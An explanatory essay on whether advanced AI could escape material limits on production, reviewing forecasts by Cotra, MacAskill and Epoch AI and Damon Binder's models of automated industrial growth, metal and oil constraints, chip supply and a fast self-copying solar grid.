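# Whether advanced AI could overcome material bottlenecks by inventing new technologies

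## The argument that a superintelligent system could escape material limits

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a population of AI systems, far better than the best human experts at nearly all cognitive work. Writers who expect such systems disagree about how much they could change in the physical world. A material bottleneck is a shortage of raw materials, energy or physical capital (mines, factories, power stations) that limits production however much intelligence is available. Some writers think a superintelligence would soon overcome such bottlenecks by inventing new technologies. They expect, for example, that it would find another conductor if copper ran short, or design machines that build factories if there were too few.

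Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. AI systems take over AI research, and each generation speeds up work on the next until the systems far surpass human experts.
2. Software copies easily, so vast numbers of these expert minds soon work on every branch of science and engineering.
3. Within years they invent technologies that human researchers would have needed decades or centuries to reach.
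4. The new technologies remove the shortages that hold production back today.

Someone could accept the argument's claims about automated research and copied minds, which concern AI, and still doubt its claims about invention and abundance, which concern metallurgy, chemistry, mining and power engineering.

### Who makes the argument, and who doubts it

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has given one of the boldest versions of this argument. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, opens with Cotra's forecast that a vast population of superhuman AI agents will "likely" develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology a year or two after they take over the work of invention. Cotra sounded less certain in an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded for the 80,000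 Hours podcast in October 2025. There, Cotra expected AI to beat the best experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. Such systems might then need a year or two to control enough machinery to make more of themselves, from raw materials to chips, though Cotra expressed "pretty wide uncertainty" about how hard that would be.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, part of the book's online supplement, they call the particular technologies in their story speculative, but think it "an easier call" that a superintelligence would end up close to the limits of physics. The example most relevant to materials is in another part of the supplement, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, which describes microscopic factories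 that copy themselves using sunlight for power and air for raw material, roughly as algae and trees do, and so would need little ore. Their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could work out how to build these factories, because they think the problem mostly requires thinking, with a fairly short phase of testing. They concede that even if the factories are physically possible, early smarter-than-human systems might not be able to build them.

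*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher Will MacAskill and colleagues, makes the weaker claim that AI will more likely than not compress a century of technological progress into a decade. In its model, research slows because ideas get harder to find as a field matures and because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's efforts. Total research effort therefore has to grow at least 600-fold over the ten years, nearly doubling every year. Even in the paper's conservative scenario, effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. The paper reaches the same conclusion after raising the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

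That result, however, is an average over all of technology. MacAskill and colleagues point out that it could occur without any progress in medicine or high-energy physics, if mathematics, computer science and fields that use simulation heavily advanced fast enough. The average therefore cannot show that the invention needed to relieve a particular shortage would come quickly. Their argument about materials barely relies on invention. They argue that humanity has used only a tiny fraction of the Earth's accessible iron, copper, carbon, aluminium and silicon, and that its energy use equals about 0.01% of the sunlight reaching the planet. They expect human labour to be the bottleneck that disappears, once robots can do the work.

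Epoch AI finds the AI half of the argument quite plausible but doubts that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main obstacle to these technologies. Other sceptics go further. As Cotra describes their view to 80,000 Hours, they point out that the richest economies have grown at a steady 2% a year for a century or more, through electrification, television, computers and the internet, and they expect any tidy story of rapid change to leave out bottlenecks that nobody thought of. Cotra replies that growth was perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC, so the 2% rate is not fixed, and that the specific bottlenecks people name tend, on inspection, to lower peak growth but leave it far above 2%.

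Growth statistics cannot settle this dispute. Sceptics who appeal to overlooked obstacles cannot say what they are, so optimists can rebut only the obstacles that have been named, which shows nothing about the rest. Progress in the debate depends on examining particular shortages and machines.

### Kinds of shortage and kinds of limit

An economy can face several kinds of shortage, and an invention that relieves one may do nothing for another. It can run short of an element such as copper. Chemistry cannot turn other metals into copper, so the options are to find more, recycle it or design products that don't need it. An economy can also run short of energy, which often lies behind an apparent shortage of metal because poorer ore generally takes more energy to process. It can lack physical capital, such as furnaces and machine tools, which can only be made with other furnaces and machine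 tools. And it can lack time, because a plant takes months or years to build and bring into operation even when its ore, power and funding are arranged.

Lithium shows how easily people mistake a shortage of capital and time for a shortage of raw material. *Lithium* (Jaskula 2026) gives the average US price of battery-grade lithium carbonate as $63,700 a ton in 2022 and $9,000 in 2025. The amount of lithium in the Earth's crust had not changed. High prices had drawn in investment, new mines and brine plants had opened, and in 2025 alone world output outside the United States rose by 31%. In 2022, buyers largely lacked capital and the time to build it. A new battery chemistry would have helped them, but so did waiting three years for supply to grow.

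The limits behind a shortage also differ. A physical limit follows from the known laws of nature. For example, turning a given ore into metal takes a minimum amount of energy, whatever the design. (How far to trust present physics on such points is a separate question.) An engineering limit comes from present methods or costs, and better technology could move it. Some engineering limits exist because nobody has a method at all. Nobody can yet build a kilogram of machinery atom by atom, for instance. Others exist because a known method costs too much, which is why mining companies leave a good deal of low-grade ore in the ground even though they know how to process it. Intelligence can't overcome a physical limit, but it may help enormously where a method is missing. The outlook for reducing costs is mixed, because costs often fall through building the same thing many thousands of times, and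 insight can only partly replace that repetition.

People most often mistake cost limits for physical ones when they read figures for mineral supply. Reserves are the part of a mineral supply that companies could mine profitably at the time of the estimate. Resources also include known deposits that are not yet profitable to mine, and deposits that geologists expect to exist but have not found. Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, puts world mine output in 2025 at 23 million tons and reserves at 980 million tons. Dividing reserves by annual output makes it seem that copper will run out in about 43 years.

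The world will almost certainly not run out of copper. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026) compares reserves to a working inventory, which companies replenish as needed. In 1970 the world's copper reserves were about 280 million tons. Miners have since extracted about 712 million tons, yet reserves have risen to 980 million. The estimate of total resources has also grown, from 1.6 billion tons in 1970 to 5 billion, including 3.5 billion in undiscovered deposits.

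This history is good evidence against simple predictions of exhaustion, but it comes from an economy that grew by a few percent a year. The growth rates people discuss for a fully automated economy include doubling every year. If copper output grew that fast, starting from 23 million tons and without recycling, miners would use up today's reserves in the sixth year. They would use up all five billion tons of resources, five times as much metal, a little over two years later, in the eighth year.

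Copper is also a questionable entry on the list of elements that humanity has hardly touched. By Flanagan's figures, miners had taken about 600 million tons by 2015, roughly 11% of an original endowment of some 5.6 billion. MacAskill and colleagues can call that fraction tiny only if they count rock too poor to qualify as a resource. Counting it may be reasonable, since a more capable industry could mine poorer rock, but the claim of abundance then depends on technology and energy.

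### The neglected half of the debate

Epoch AI complained in July 2026 that people have thought hard about how capable AI will become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. A nuclear weapon is harder to develop than an axe, no matter who develops it. Yet forecasts of nanotechnology or Dyson spheres (vast arrays of solar collectors around a star) seldom include an estimate of the work involved.

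Epoch AI considers the usual substitutes for such an estimate poor. Gross domestic product is the most popular measure of AI's impact, but a hundredfold rise in world output would not show whether anyone had built a starship. Fruit fly populations can double in days, which shows that physical things can multiply quickly but is little evidence about whether factories can.

Epoch AI proposes a three-step procedure. The researcher first picks a technology and defines it concretely, for example an interstellar probe that lands in a new star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. The researcher then states explicit assumptions about the AI. These might be that each system matches a human remote worker and needs the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip, to run. Or they might specify how many AI workers there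 are, how fast they think and what machinery they control. Finally, the researcher estimates how long those workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Most of this builds on exploratory engineering, working out from known physics whether a device that nobody can yet build could work. Epoch AI's most striking example is a study by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who took a 1980s design for a self-copying probe, added a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued that humanity could within decades launch a project to settle the whole reachable universe. Epoch AI wants to add the AI workforce to this kind of analysis. It knows of only one public attempt to do so, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could build and expand.

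The obvious objection is that exploratory engineering does not work, because the future is too uncertain. Epoch AI answers with two successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one first left the atmosphere. The calculation rests on an equation that now carries Tsiolkovsky's name:

Δv = v_e ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the speed the rocket gains, v_e is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass at launch and m₁ is its mass once the fuel is spent. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres per second, leaving aside air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb. Liquid hydrogen and oxygen give an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second, so the rocket must weigh about 12 times as much full as empty, which is hard but feasible. Gunpowder gives about 1 kilometre per second, so the rocket would have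 to weigh more than 70,000 times as much full as empty. An engineer could use this calculation to reject gunpowder and choose hydrogen and oxygen before anyone had built either rocket.

Arthur C. Clarke similarly saw that three satellites could relay radio, television and telephone signals to nearly the whole globe, about 19 years before satellites did so reliably. Each would orbit above the equator at the height where a satellite circles the Earth once a day, and so stay over one spot.

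Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose these examples to illustrate its point, and that the record might look much less favorable if all the failed attempts were visible. The examples also give little help with estimating time or resources, which is the final step of Epoch AI's procedure. Tsiolkovsky and Clarke showed that something could work, which Epoch AI itself considers easier than predicting when it will exist, and the hardware still took decades even though both men had the physics right.

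Yudkowsky and Soares give another example in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* that supports the same conclusion. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that, at 100 atoms per bit, every book ever written would fit into a cube a two-hundredth of an inch wide. DNA already stored information more densely than that, so physics allowed it. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the prediction a triumph, given how far miniaturisation has come. But by their figures, the storage element of a two-terabyte memory card, if it is a cube, still holds roughly 6,000 times less data per unit of volume than Feynman's cube would.

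A different objection is that nobody can model a mind far beyond their own. Epoch AI responds by considering a billion AI systems, each only as good as the top human experts. If they could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter systems surely could too. But a superintelligence might still succeed if the expert-level systems failed, in which case the analysis would only show which extra abilities it needs.

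Anyone who proposes a technology as a way out of material limits therefore needs to explain which bottleneck it would lift, whether known physics allows it, whether it lacks a method, a cheaper method or the machinery to apply it, and how large the gain would be. The size of the gain is easy to overlook. Flanagan lists aluminium as a substitute for copper in power cable, where it already works, so neither physics nor a missing method stands in the way. But replacing all of an economy's copper cable would require aluminium, smelters and a great deal of electricity to run them, so it would relieve the copper shortage partly by adding to other shortages.

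## An automated economy that uses only today's production methods

In a series of posts called *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast an economy could grow without new inventions. This gives a baseline for judging what inventions would add. Binder supposes that robots and AI systems do all the work that people now do and that nothing else changes, so every steelworks, power station and machine shop still uses the methods of American industry in 2017. On these assumptions, output could double in about a year.

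Today's economy takes decades to double, mainly because factories can make more machines but not more workers to run them. Extra machines would soon stand idle. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that people therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also make workers, reinvesting far more would be profitable.

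### Input-output tables and von Neumann's growth rate

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry, such as how much electricity and ore goes into aluminium and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project American steel requirements for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds. The mathematician John von Neumann showed, in a paper published in German in 1937, how to compute the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

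A toy economy with two industries, steel and machines, shows how the calculation works. Robots do all the work and count as machines. A machine in a steelworks makes 10 tons of steel a year. A machine in a machine shop builds one new machine a year, using 5 tons of steel. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Suppose the economy has 300 machines. It grows fastest with 100 of them in steelworks and 200 in machine shops, because the steelworks then make 1,000 tons of steel, exactly what the machine shops need to build 200 new machines. Thirty machines wear out, so the stock grows by 170, or 57%. With 200 machines in steelworks and 100 in machine shops, the economy gains only 70 machines and has 1,500 tons of steel left over.

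The same answer comes from an equation. If the shops build m machines a year, they need 5m tons of steel, which takes 0.5m machines in steelworks. The shops themselves hold m machines, so the total stock is 1.5m. New machines have to cover both wear and growth at rate g:

m = (0.1 + g) × 1.5m, so g = 1/1.5 − 0.1 ≈ 0.57 per year

If growth compounds continuously, the doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 1.2 years. For many industries the equation becomes

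x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the output of each industry, A the materials that each unit of output uses up, D the replacements for worn-out capital, and B the stock of capital that each unit of yearly output requires. There is one highest possible value of g, and one mix of industries that can sustain it.

### The calculation for the United States

Binder solves this equation for 398 American industries, plus one that makes robots and another that runs data centres. A robot body costs $30,000 and works nearly every hour of the year, so it is equivalent to about four full-time workers. At $30 an hour, it would earn back its cost in six weeks. For computing, Binder relies on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that a thousand trillion operations a second would probably match a human brain. By that estimate, an eight-chip server, which costs about $425,000 including its share of the data centre,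 could do the thinking of about 130 workers.

The table gives Binder's results as each complication joins the ones above it. "Round the clock" means wartime-style operation, with realistic pauses for maintenance.

| Complication added | Growth per year, present operating hours | Growth per year, round the clock | Doubling time, round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
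| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Twice the capital for mining and fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The last row is the least certain, because it depends on how much people choose to reinvest. Binder's illustration uses a standard economic model of saving. In the later article, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. Binder expects competition to push reinvestment higher, since a country that reinvested everything would produce about twice as much within two years as an initially equal rival that reinvested half.

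The price of an automated worker clearly matters to growth, even though robots and computing look cheap. In the detailed results, a tenfold rise in their cost reduces round-the-clock growth from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from under eleven months to about a year and a half. That is still very fast by historical standards, but it doesn't support Binder's claim that such a rise would not affect growth significantly.

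Assuming 2017 methods probably understates what existing knowledge allows. For seven decades American companies replaced workers with expensive machines, which made sense while labour was expensive. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder finds that this shift has more than halved the maximum growth rate since 1947. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery would suit a robot economy better than a 2017 mill with five workers and a lot of machinery. Binder lets industries choose among old and new methods, removes offices and other things that exist only for human staff, and assumes cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. With these changes, the central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

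The evidence for this faster figure is weaker. Only 97 of the 398 industries make goods that Binder could compare across the decades, and the estimates of how much cheaper each kind of equipment could become came from the AI model Claude and aren't based on measurements. Construction delays also reduce growth more as growth speeds up. If k is the yearly output from a unit of capital and τ is the delay before new capital starts work, the growth rate g satisfies g = k e^(−gτ). With a six-month delay, capital that could otherwise grow at 2 per year grows at only 1.13. Doubling k to 4 raises the growth rate to only 1.71.

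### Why metals barely slow growth

Companies mine their best ores first, so a fast-growing economy would soon have to mine poorer ones. When ore contains half as much metal, miners must dig and crush twice as much rock to get the same amount, which roughly doubles the mining equipment needed per ton of metal. Smelting costs per ton of metal stay about the same, because mills concentrate the ore to a standard grade before it reaches the smelter.

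Binder estimates that the copper content of ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% now. Doubling the world's capital stock would push the poorest ore in use down to 0.37% copper, and quintupling it would push that ore down to 0.25%. At 0.25%, each ton of copper would need twice as much mining capital as today. Binder expects that over the first several doublings, copper, nickel, lead and zinc will need two to three times the present capital per ton, and iron and other ores about 1.5 times. Together these increases lower the growth rate from 0.788 to about 0.77 per year, which lengthens the doubling time of ten and a half months by about eight days.

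The effect is so small because mining is a small industry, accounting for about 1% of output and roughly 4% of the supply chain for investment goods. In the toy economy, steelmaking uses a third of all machines, so doubling the machines needed per ton of steel would reduce growth from 0.57 to 0.40. If steelmaking used only 1% of the machines, the same change would reduce growth by less than 0.01. Metals also stay in use. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in buildings and equipment, so an economy needs new copper mainly to expand.

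But this reassurance covers only the first few doublings of the capital stock, and an economy growing at its maximum rate would expand that stock tenfold in three or four years. About 800 million tons of copper have already been extracted, so nine more copies of today's stock would take some 7.2 billion tons, well above the U.S. Geological Survey's estimate of 5 billion tons of remaining resources. Near 0.1% copper, miners may also hit what the geologist Brian Skinner called a mineralogical barrier. In poorer rock, the copper atoms sit inside common silicate minerals instead of in separate grains of ore, and freeing them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder accepts that the smooth cost estimates probably fail there. Keeping metal cheap beyond the first few doublings therefore depends on substitution, and Binder expects electrical industries to switch to aluminium,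 which makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust.

Gold and silver are a harder case. One critic calculated that extracting today's output of both metals from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. Gold alone makes that scale believable. Common rock holds a few grams of gold per thousand tons, so matching current mine output of about 3,000 tons a year would require processing roughly a trillion tons of rock. Binder's calculation doesn't cover this possibility. It groups gold and silver with iron and other ores and tests increases in mining capital of up to 20 times, which lower growth to 0.64.

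An economy would have no reason to go that far, though. Most gold goes into jewellery and bars, and electronics makers could melt down some of the large stock that people already own. Buyers would also use less gold as it became more expensive. The critic's figure gives good reason to think that gold production could not keep doubling, but little reason to think that steel and machinery production would stop doubling too.

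### Why oil matters more

Oil and gas extraction uses far more capital than any other kind of mining. If it needed five times as much capital, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.58, whereas the same increase for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would lower growth only to 0.78. People also burn most oil, so they can't recover it from old equipment as they can copper.

Producers have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil so far, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that roughly a third of past consumption, 500 billion barrels, went into building the capital that exists today. This is a rough estimate based on investment's share of world output and the heavy energy use of industries that make capital goods. Quadrupling the capital stock would mean building three more copies of it, which would take all 1,500 billion remaining barrels and leave none for transport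 and other uses during construction. When Binder includes those uses, each extra copy takes 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, so the oil runs out after about two copies at most.

Gas would last until the economy was perhaps eight to ten times larger, and coal much longer, but burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. The alternative is to run industry on electricity from other sources. These need more capital for each unit of power, so growth slows. At 2023 costs, an economy powered by solar panels with four hours of battery storage would double in about 22 months, and one powered by nuclear plants in about 17. Projected costs for 2030 bring the solar figure down to 18 months. Even that is generous to solar power, since four hours of storage won't carry a grid through a winter night. (Binder's solar grid, meant to copy itself within weeks, calls for new designs and belongs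 to a later case.)

Oil is therefore the one large shortage in this baseline, and solar panels, batteries and reactors can relieve it without any new invention. However, more of the economy's machinery then has to go into producing energy, which leaves less for producing more machinery.

### Getting there from today's economy

The maximum growth rate applies to an economy already organised for growth. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output today but 17% in Binder's fastest-growing mix, and primary metals rise from 0.6% to nearly 7%. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition from the present economy without letting consumption fall. Machinery and metal output double within months. Energy output, which Binder considers the best single measure of the economy's size, takes much longer because power plants need a lot of capital. With half of output reinvested and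 a half-year construction delay, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a longer path in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that divides industrial growth into three stages:

1. AI systems direct human workers. Better instructions double each worker's output, better management triples that of firms, and office workers who move to manual jobs double the workforce. Multiplied together, these gains raise physical output about tenfold.
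2. Robots take over the physical work and build more robots and factories. With present physical technology, their number doubles in about a year.
3. Very small machines build a wide range of structures. Davidson and Hadshar suggest, by analogy with living organisms, that such machines might double in days or weeks.

Only the second stage matches Binder's baseline, since the third needs technology that nobody has. The tenfold gain in the first stage looks too high, because doubling the number of workers can't double the steel from a furnace that already runs at capacity. The tripling from better management is also hard to reconcile with Binder's figures for American factories. In those figures, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more from its inputs than the average plant, and better management, research and training could close only about a third of the spread between plants.

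For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar start with US manufacturing, which adds about 48 cents of value a year for each dollar of its physical capital. This implies a doubling time of two years, which they shorten to a year or less because they expect AI systems to run factories better. They also estimate how soon a $100,000 humanoid robot could pay for itself. A simple calculation gives five months, but new factories take time and money to build, so their estimate is again about a year. Their agreement with Binder is weaker support than it appears, because they credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method. They also expect robots to become cheaper with experience, so that the growth rate doubles after one to five doublings of the robot population. They warn that some other kind of equipment might improve more slowly and limit overall growth.

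### Whether chips would be the bottleneck

Advanced chips are the most obvious candidate for such a holdup. Every automated worker needs them, and the most advanced require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print tiny circuit patterns and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an engineer at a Samsung chip plant argues that AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed, even with capable robots, would raise growth in advanced chip capacity only from 14% a year to about 17 or 18% over the next two to three years. The engineer calls the growth figure a guess. Robots would add little because the plants already run almost automatically. A silicon wafer can take months to pass through thousands of steps, and engineers have to run real wafers to find out why chips fail.

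Recent events support part of this argument. ASML has said it can't meet demand in 2027 or 2028. Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) reports plans to expand capacity by 30% in each of those years, to 110 machines a year by 2028 and perhaps a dozen more. The first phase of a new site won't open until 2029. Growth of 30% a year suggests that the engineer's forecast is somewhat low, although chip output may not rise in step with machine sales. Even at that rate, capacity would take more than two and a half years to double.

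In reply to a similar objection, Binder, who posts as djbinder, argued that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that a larger chip industry can make up for long lead times. This argument works once that larger industry exists, but it applies less to the years before then, when a shortage of an indispensable part can stop production even if the part is cheap. Binder also conceded that a chip bottleneck might be hidden within one of the transition model's broad industries. The model has only 71 industries, too few to show lithography separately.

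Full automation would remove some of the obstacles. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, find that a shortage of skilled people limits how much computing capacity the industry can build by 2034, and Binder's scenario assumes that shortage away. The remaining obstacles depend on how much computing an automated worker needs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's shipments of one family of AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 at the equivalent of 2 million H100s. At Binder's rate of 130 workers per eight chips, those shipments could run more than 30 million workers, or about 325,000 if each worker needed a hundred times as much computing. Both figures fall within Carlsmith's plausible range, which spans a factor of ten thousand. Binder agrees that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth badly, but expects them to fall quickly.

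### Possible growth and likely growth

A forum user who shared Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), remarked that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". This fairly describes the calculation, which assumes full automation and finds the fastest growth that production methods would then permit. Binder answers that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. They may be right, but they need an argument about technology to support that prediction.

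The economists Jones and Tonetti offer something closer to such an argument. In their model, tasks depend on one another, so the tasks that improve most slowly hold back total output however good machines become at everything else. Historically, growth has required people to keep automating new tasks as well as improving existing machines. Binder replies that production could still grow a lot even if a few tasks were not automated. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. At one doubling a year, engineers would have a little over four years to automate that last task before growth stalled.

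## A solar power grid designed to rebuild itself in weeks

Oil was the one large shortage in an economy that used only existing methods, and solar panels could relieve it only by slowing growth. In June 2026 Binder published a design for a solar grid that would avoid most of this slowdown. Its panels, cables and batteries are so light that in about ten days the grid could generate the energy needed to build a copy of itself. With factories and delays included, the grid would double in about 16 days. The design relies on known physics and uses no nanotechnology, but nobody has built it.

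### Why energy payback time caps growth

Building a power system takes energy, and its energy payback time is how long it must run to produce that much. For example, a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. A fleet of 1,000 such panels produces 10,000 megajoules a day, enough to make 100 more. Even if the fleet puts all its output into new panels, it can grow by only 10% a day. In general,

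g ≤ 1/T, so the doubling time is at least T × ln 2

where g is the growth rate and T is the payback time. With a payback time of ten days, the fleet needs at least 6.9 days to double. The rest of the economy needs energy too, so it can't outgrow the panels for long, even if steel, land and robots cost nothing.

*Energy and Growth*, a working paper by Lemoine (2025), reaches a related result for economies that get their energy from deposits. If each deposit yields too little, the economy cannot reinvest energy fast enough to keep opening new ones, and it never settles into steady growth.

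Other industries also have payback times, since steelworks contain steel and machine tools are made with machine tools. Binder calculates them for an electrified economy with robot workers, round-the-clock factories and today's solar farms. Machine tool manufacturing has a payback time of about 29 days. Electricity generation takes 1.57 years, which by itself caps growth at 0.64 per year. The whole economy grows at 0.48 per year, doubling in about 17 months. Electricity is the tightest constraint, so a grid with a much shorter payback time would speed up growth considerably.

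### The least energy a material can cost

A grid's payback time depends on how much material it contains and on the energy spent to produce each kilogram, called the embodied energy. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy, the Gibbs floor, for turning natural feedstock into a given material. For iron, that is the energy needed to separate the metal from the oxygen in its ore.

Existing plants are already fairly close to that minimum for the main metals. *Energy demand for materials in an international context* (Worrell and Carreon, 2017) gives a minimum of 6.6 gigajoules a ton for iron, while modern blast furnaces use 12.5 to 15. It gives a minimum of 6 megawatt-hours a ton for turning refined aluminium oxide into metal, while the best smelters use just under 13. Across all the steps of aluminium production, the paper finds that inefficiencies raise energy use to three or four times the minimum.

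Published figures can make the remaining gap look larger than it is. *World Best Practice Energy Intensity Values for Selected Industrial Sectors* (Worrell, Price and colleagues, 2007) gives two best-practice values for aluminium. The plants themselves use 70.6 gigajoules a ton, and the total rises to 174 when it includes the fuel wasted in generating and delivering their electricity. A smelter that runs on solar power avoids most of that waste, so the lower value is the better comparison. It is about 2.4 times the floor of 29 gigajoules a ton that Binder calculates.

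Even a superintelligence could therefore reduce the energy needed to produce iron or aluminium by at most a factor of two or three, and probably by less in practice. Worrell and Carreon call the remaining potential "elusive" because of constraints on process design and reactor materials. *Aluminum Climate Impact 2025* (Hasanbeigi and Springer, 2025) finds only modest efficiency gains under current technologies and policies.

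Better methods might achieve more with other metals. Manufacturers still make titanium by an energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed. For copper from sulfide ores, the Gibbs floor (the theoretical minimum energy) is below zero, because oxidising the sulfur releases more energy than freeing the metal takes. Most of the energy used to produce copper goes into crushing rock, about 200 tons for each ton of metal. But copper and nickel together account for only about 4% of the energy needed to build Binder's grid.

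Using less material saves much more than switching to a cheaper one. Most solid materials cost within a factor of ten of one another per kilogram, but a layer's thickness can vary by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Binder therefore makes each part as light as its function allows.

### The design, part by part

Everything in the grid needs to last only one year. Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because most of their mass is there to help them survive decades outdoors. A grid that doubles every few weeks gains little from that durability. Once growth stopped, replacing the whole grid every year would take only about 3% of its output, assuming the equipment generates the energy used to make it in ten days. This figure excludes the upkeep of factories.

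The panel is a plastic film, more like the sheeting farmers lay over soil than a glass module. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, including the steel staples that hold it to the ground. Two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly, convert sunlight to electricity. The upper layer captures visible light and the lower one captures near-infrared. Each is half a micrometre thick, which is enough to absorb about 99% of the light it can use.

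The absorbing layers account for only about 7% of the energy needed to make the panel. Plastic sheets account for nearly half, and thin aluminium oxide moisture barriers account for most of the rest. At a sunny site, with 25% efficiency and allowances for dust and heat, each square metre delivers about 40 watts averaged over day and night. Making the panel alone takes 4.1 megajoules per square metre, which it generates in about 28 hours. An ideal cell of this type would convert about 46% of sunlight, so better cells of this type could not double the output.

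Copper cables carry current from each hectare of panels to a converter at its centre, which raises the voltage for long-distance transmission. The cables add about 43 grams per square metre. Silicon carbide would make better switches for the converter, but pure enough crystals grow too slowly for an economy that doubles in weeks. Binder therefore uses ordinary silicon, which requires a magnetic core 2.7 times as heavy.

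**Transmission line.** Two aluminium conductors, held at 500,000 volts above and below ground potential, carry the power to its users. The share of power lost on the way is

loss = ρLP / (2AV²)

where ρ is the metal's resistivity, L the length of the line, P the power it carries, A the cross-section of each conductor and V the voltage. Doubling the voltage cuts the aluminium needed by three-quarters, but it also requires taller and heavier towers. At Binder's chosen voltage the steel towers weigh more than four times as much as the aluminium, and the line loses about 10% of its power over 1,000 km. The aluminium accounts for about half of the line's energy cost, which limits what a lossless conductor could save.

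**Storage.** Chemical bonds limit how much energy a kilogram of matter can store, because a material under too much strain breaks apart. They also determine how much energy it takes to make the material. Building a storage device therefore tends to take several times as much energy as the device can hold, unless its main ingredient takes almost no energy to obtain.

Binder uses an iron-ore battery. Charging turns the ore into metallic iron, and discharging lets the iron react with oxygen from the air. Each megajoule of capacity takes 3.8 megajoules to build, or 1.1 at the Gibbs floor. The largest share goes to the first charge, which must supply three electrons per iron atom, while discharging returns only two. Later cycles return about 55% of the energy put in. Lithium-ion batteries return 85 to 90% but need roughly ten times as much material per unit of energy stored.

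The batteries can supply the grid's average output for about 12 hours. That covers a night but not several cloudy days, so the design suits reliably sunny places.

The table shows the energy needed to build each part for every watt delivered 1,000 km away. A watt is one joule per second, so replacing 0.90 megajoules at one watt takes 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days.

| Part | Current energy cost (MJ per watt) | Cost at the Gibbs floor (MJ per watt) |
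|---|---|---|
| Panel | 0.154 | 0.047 |
| Cables, converter and line | 0.572 | 0.200 |
| Storage | 0.174 | 0.048 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Payback time | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |

Building the equipment that moves electricity takes more energy than building the equipment that captures it. Putting factories beside the panels would cut the payback time to 4.3 days, even with no improvement in how industry makes materials. This would shorten the payback time almost as much as perfecting every industrial process in the chain.

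### From a ten-day payback to a sixteen-day doubling

The payback time covers the energy that goes directly into the grid's parts. It leaves out delays and the energy needed to build smelters, workshops and trucks.

Most smelters in a fast-growing economy are new, so the energy used to build them can't be spread over decades of production, as it can in a slowly growing economy. If the economy grows at rate g, its machines are on average 1/g old, so at 10% a day the average machine is ten days old. An aluminium smelting cell takes about 16 days to use as much energy as went into building it. At 10% daily growth, building the cells would therefore take more energy per ton of aluminium than the smelting and everything else that goes into the metal combined.

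Binder makes this comparison for 36 processes and combines them in one equation:

gT₀ + g²S = 1

Here T₀ is the 10.4-day payback. S is the sum of each process's contribution to that payback multiplied by the time its plant takes to break even, which comes to 154 square days. The solution is a growth rate of 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days.

Delays slow growth further because energy spent early could have built something else in the meantime. If the grid grows at a rate of g per day, energy committed τ days before a panel starts work counts e^(gτ) times as much. When factories are next to each other, the average delay in making the grid's parts is only 2.4 days, much of it spent installing equipment and waiting for sunrise.

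| What the calculation includes | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in the grid's parts | 35 | 7 days |
| Parts and processing delays | 29 | 9 days |
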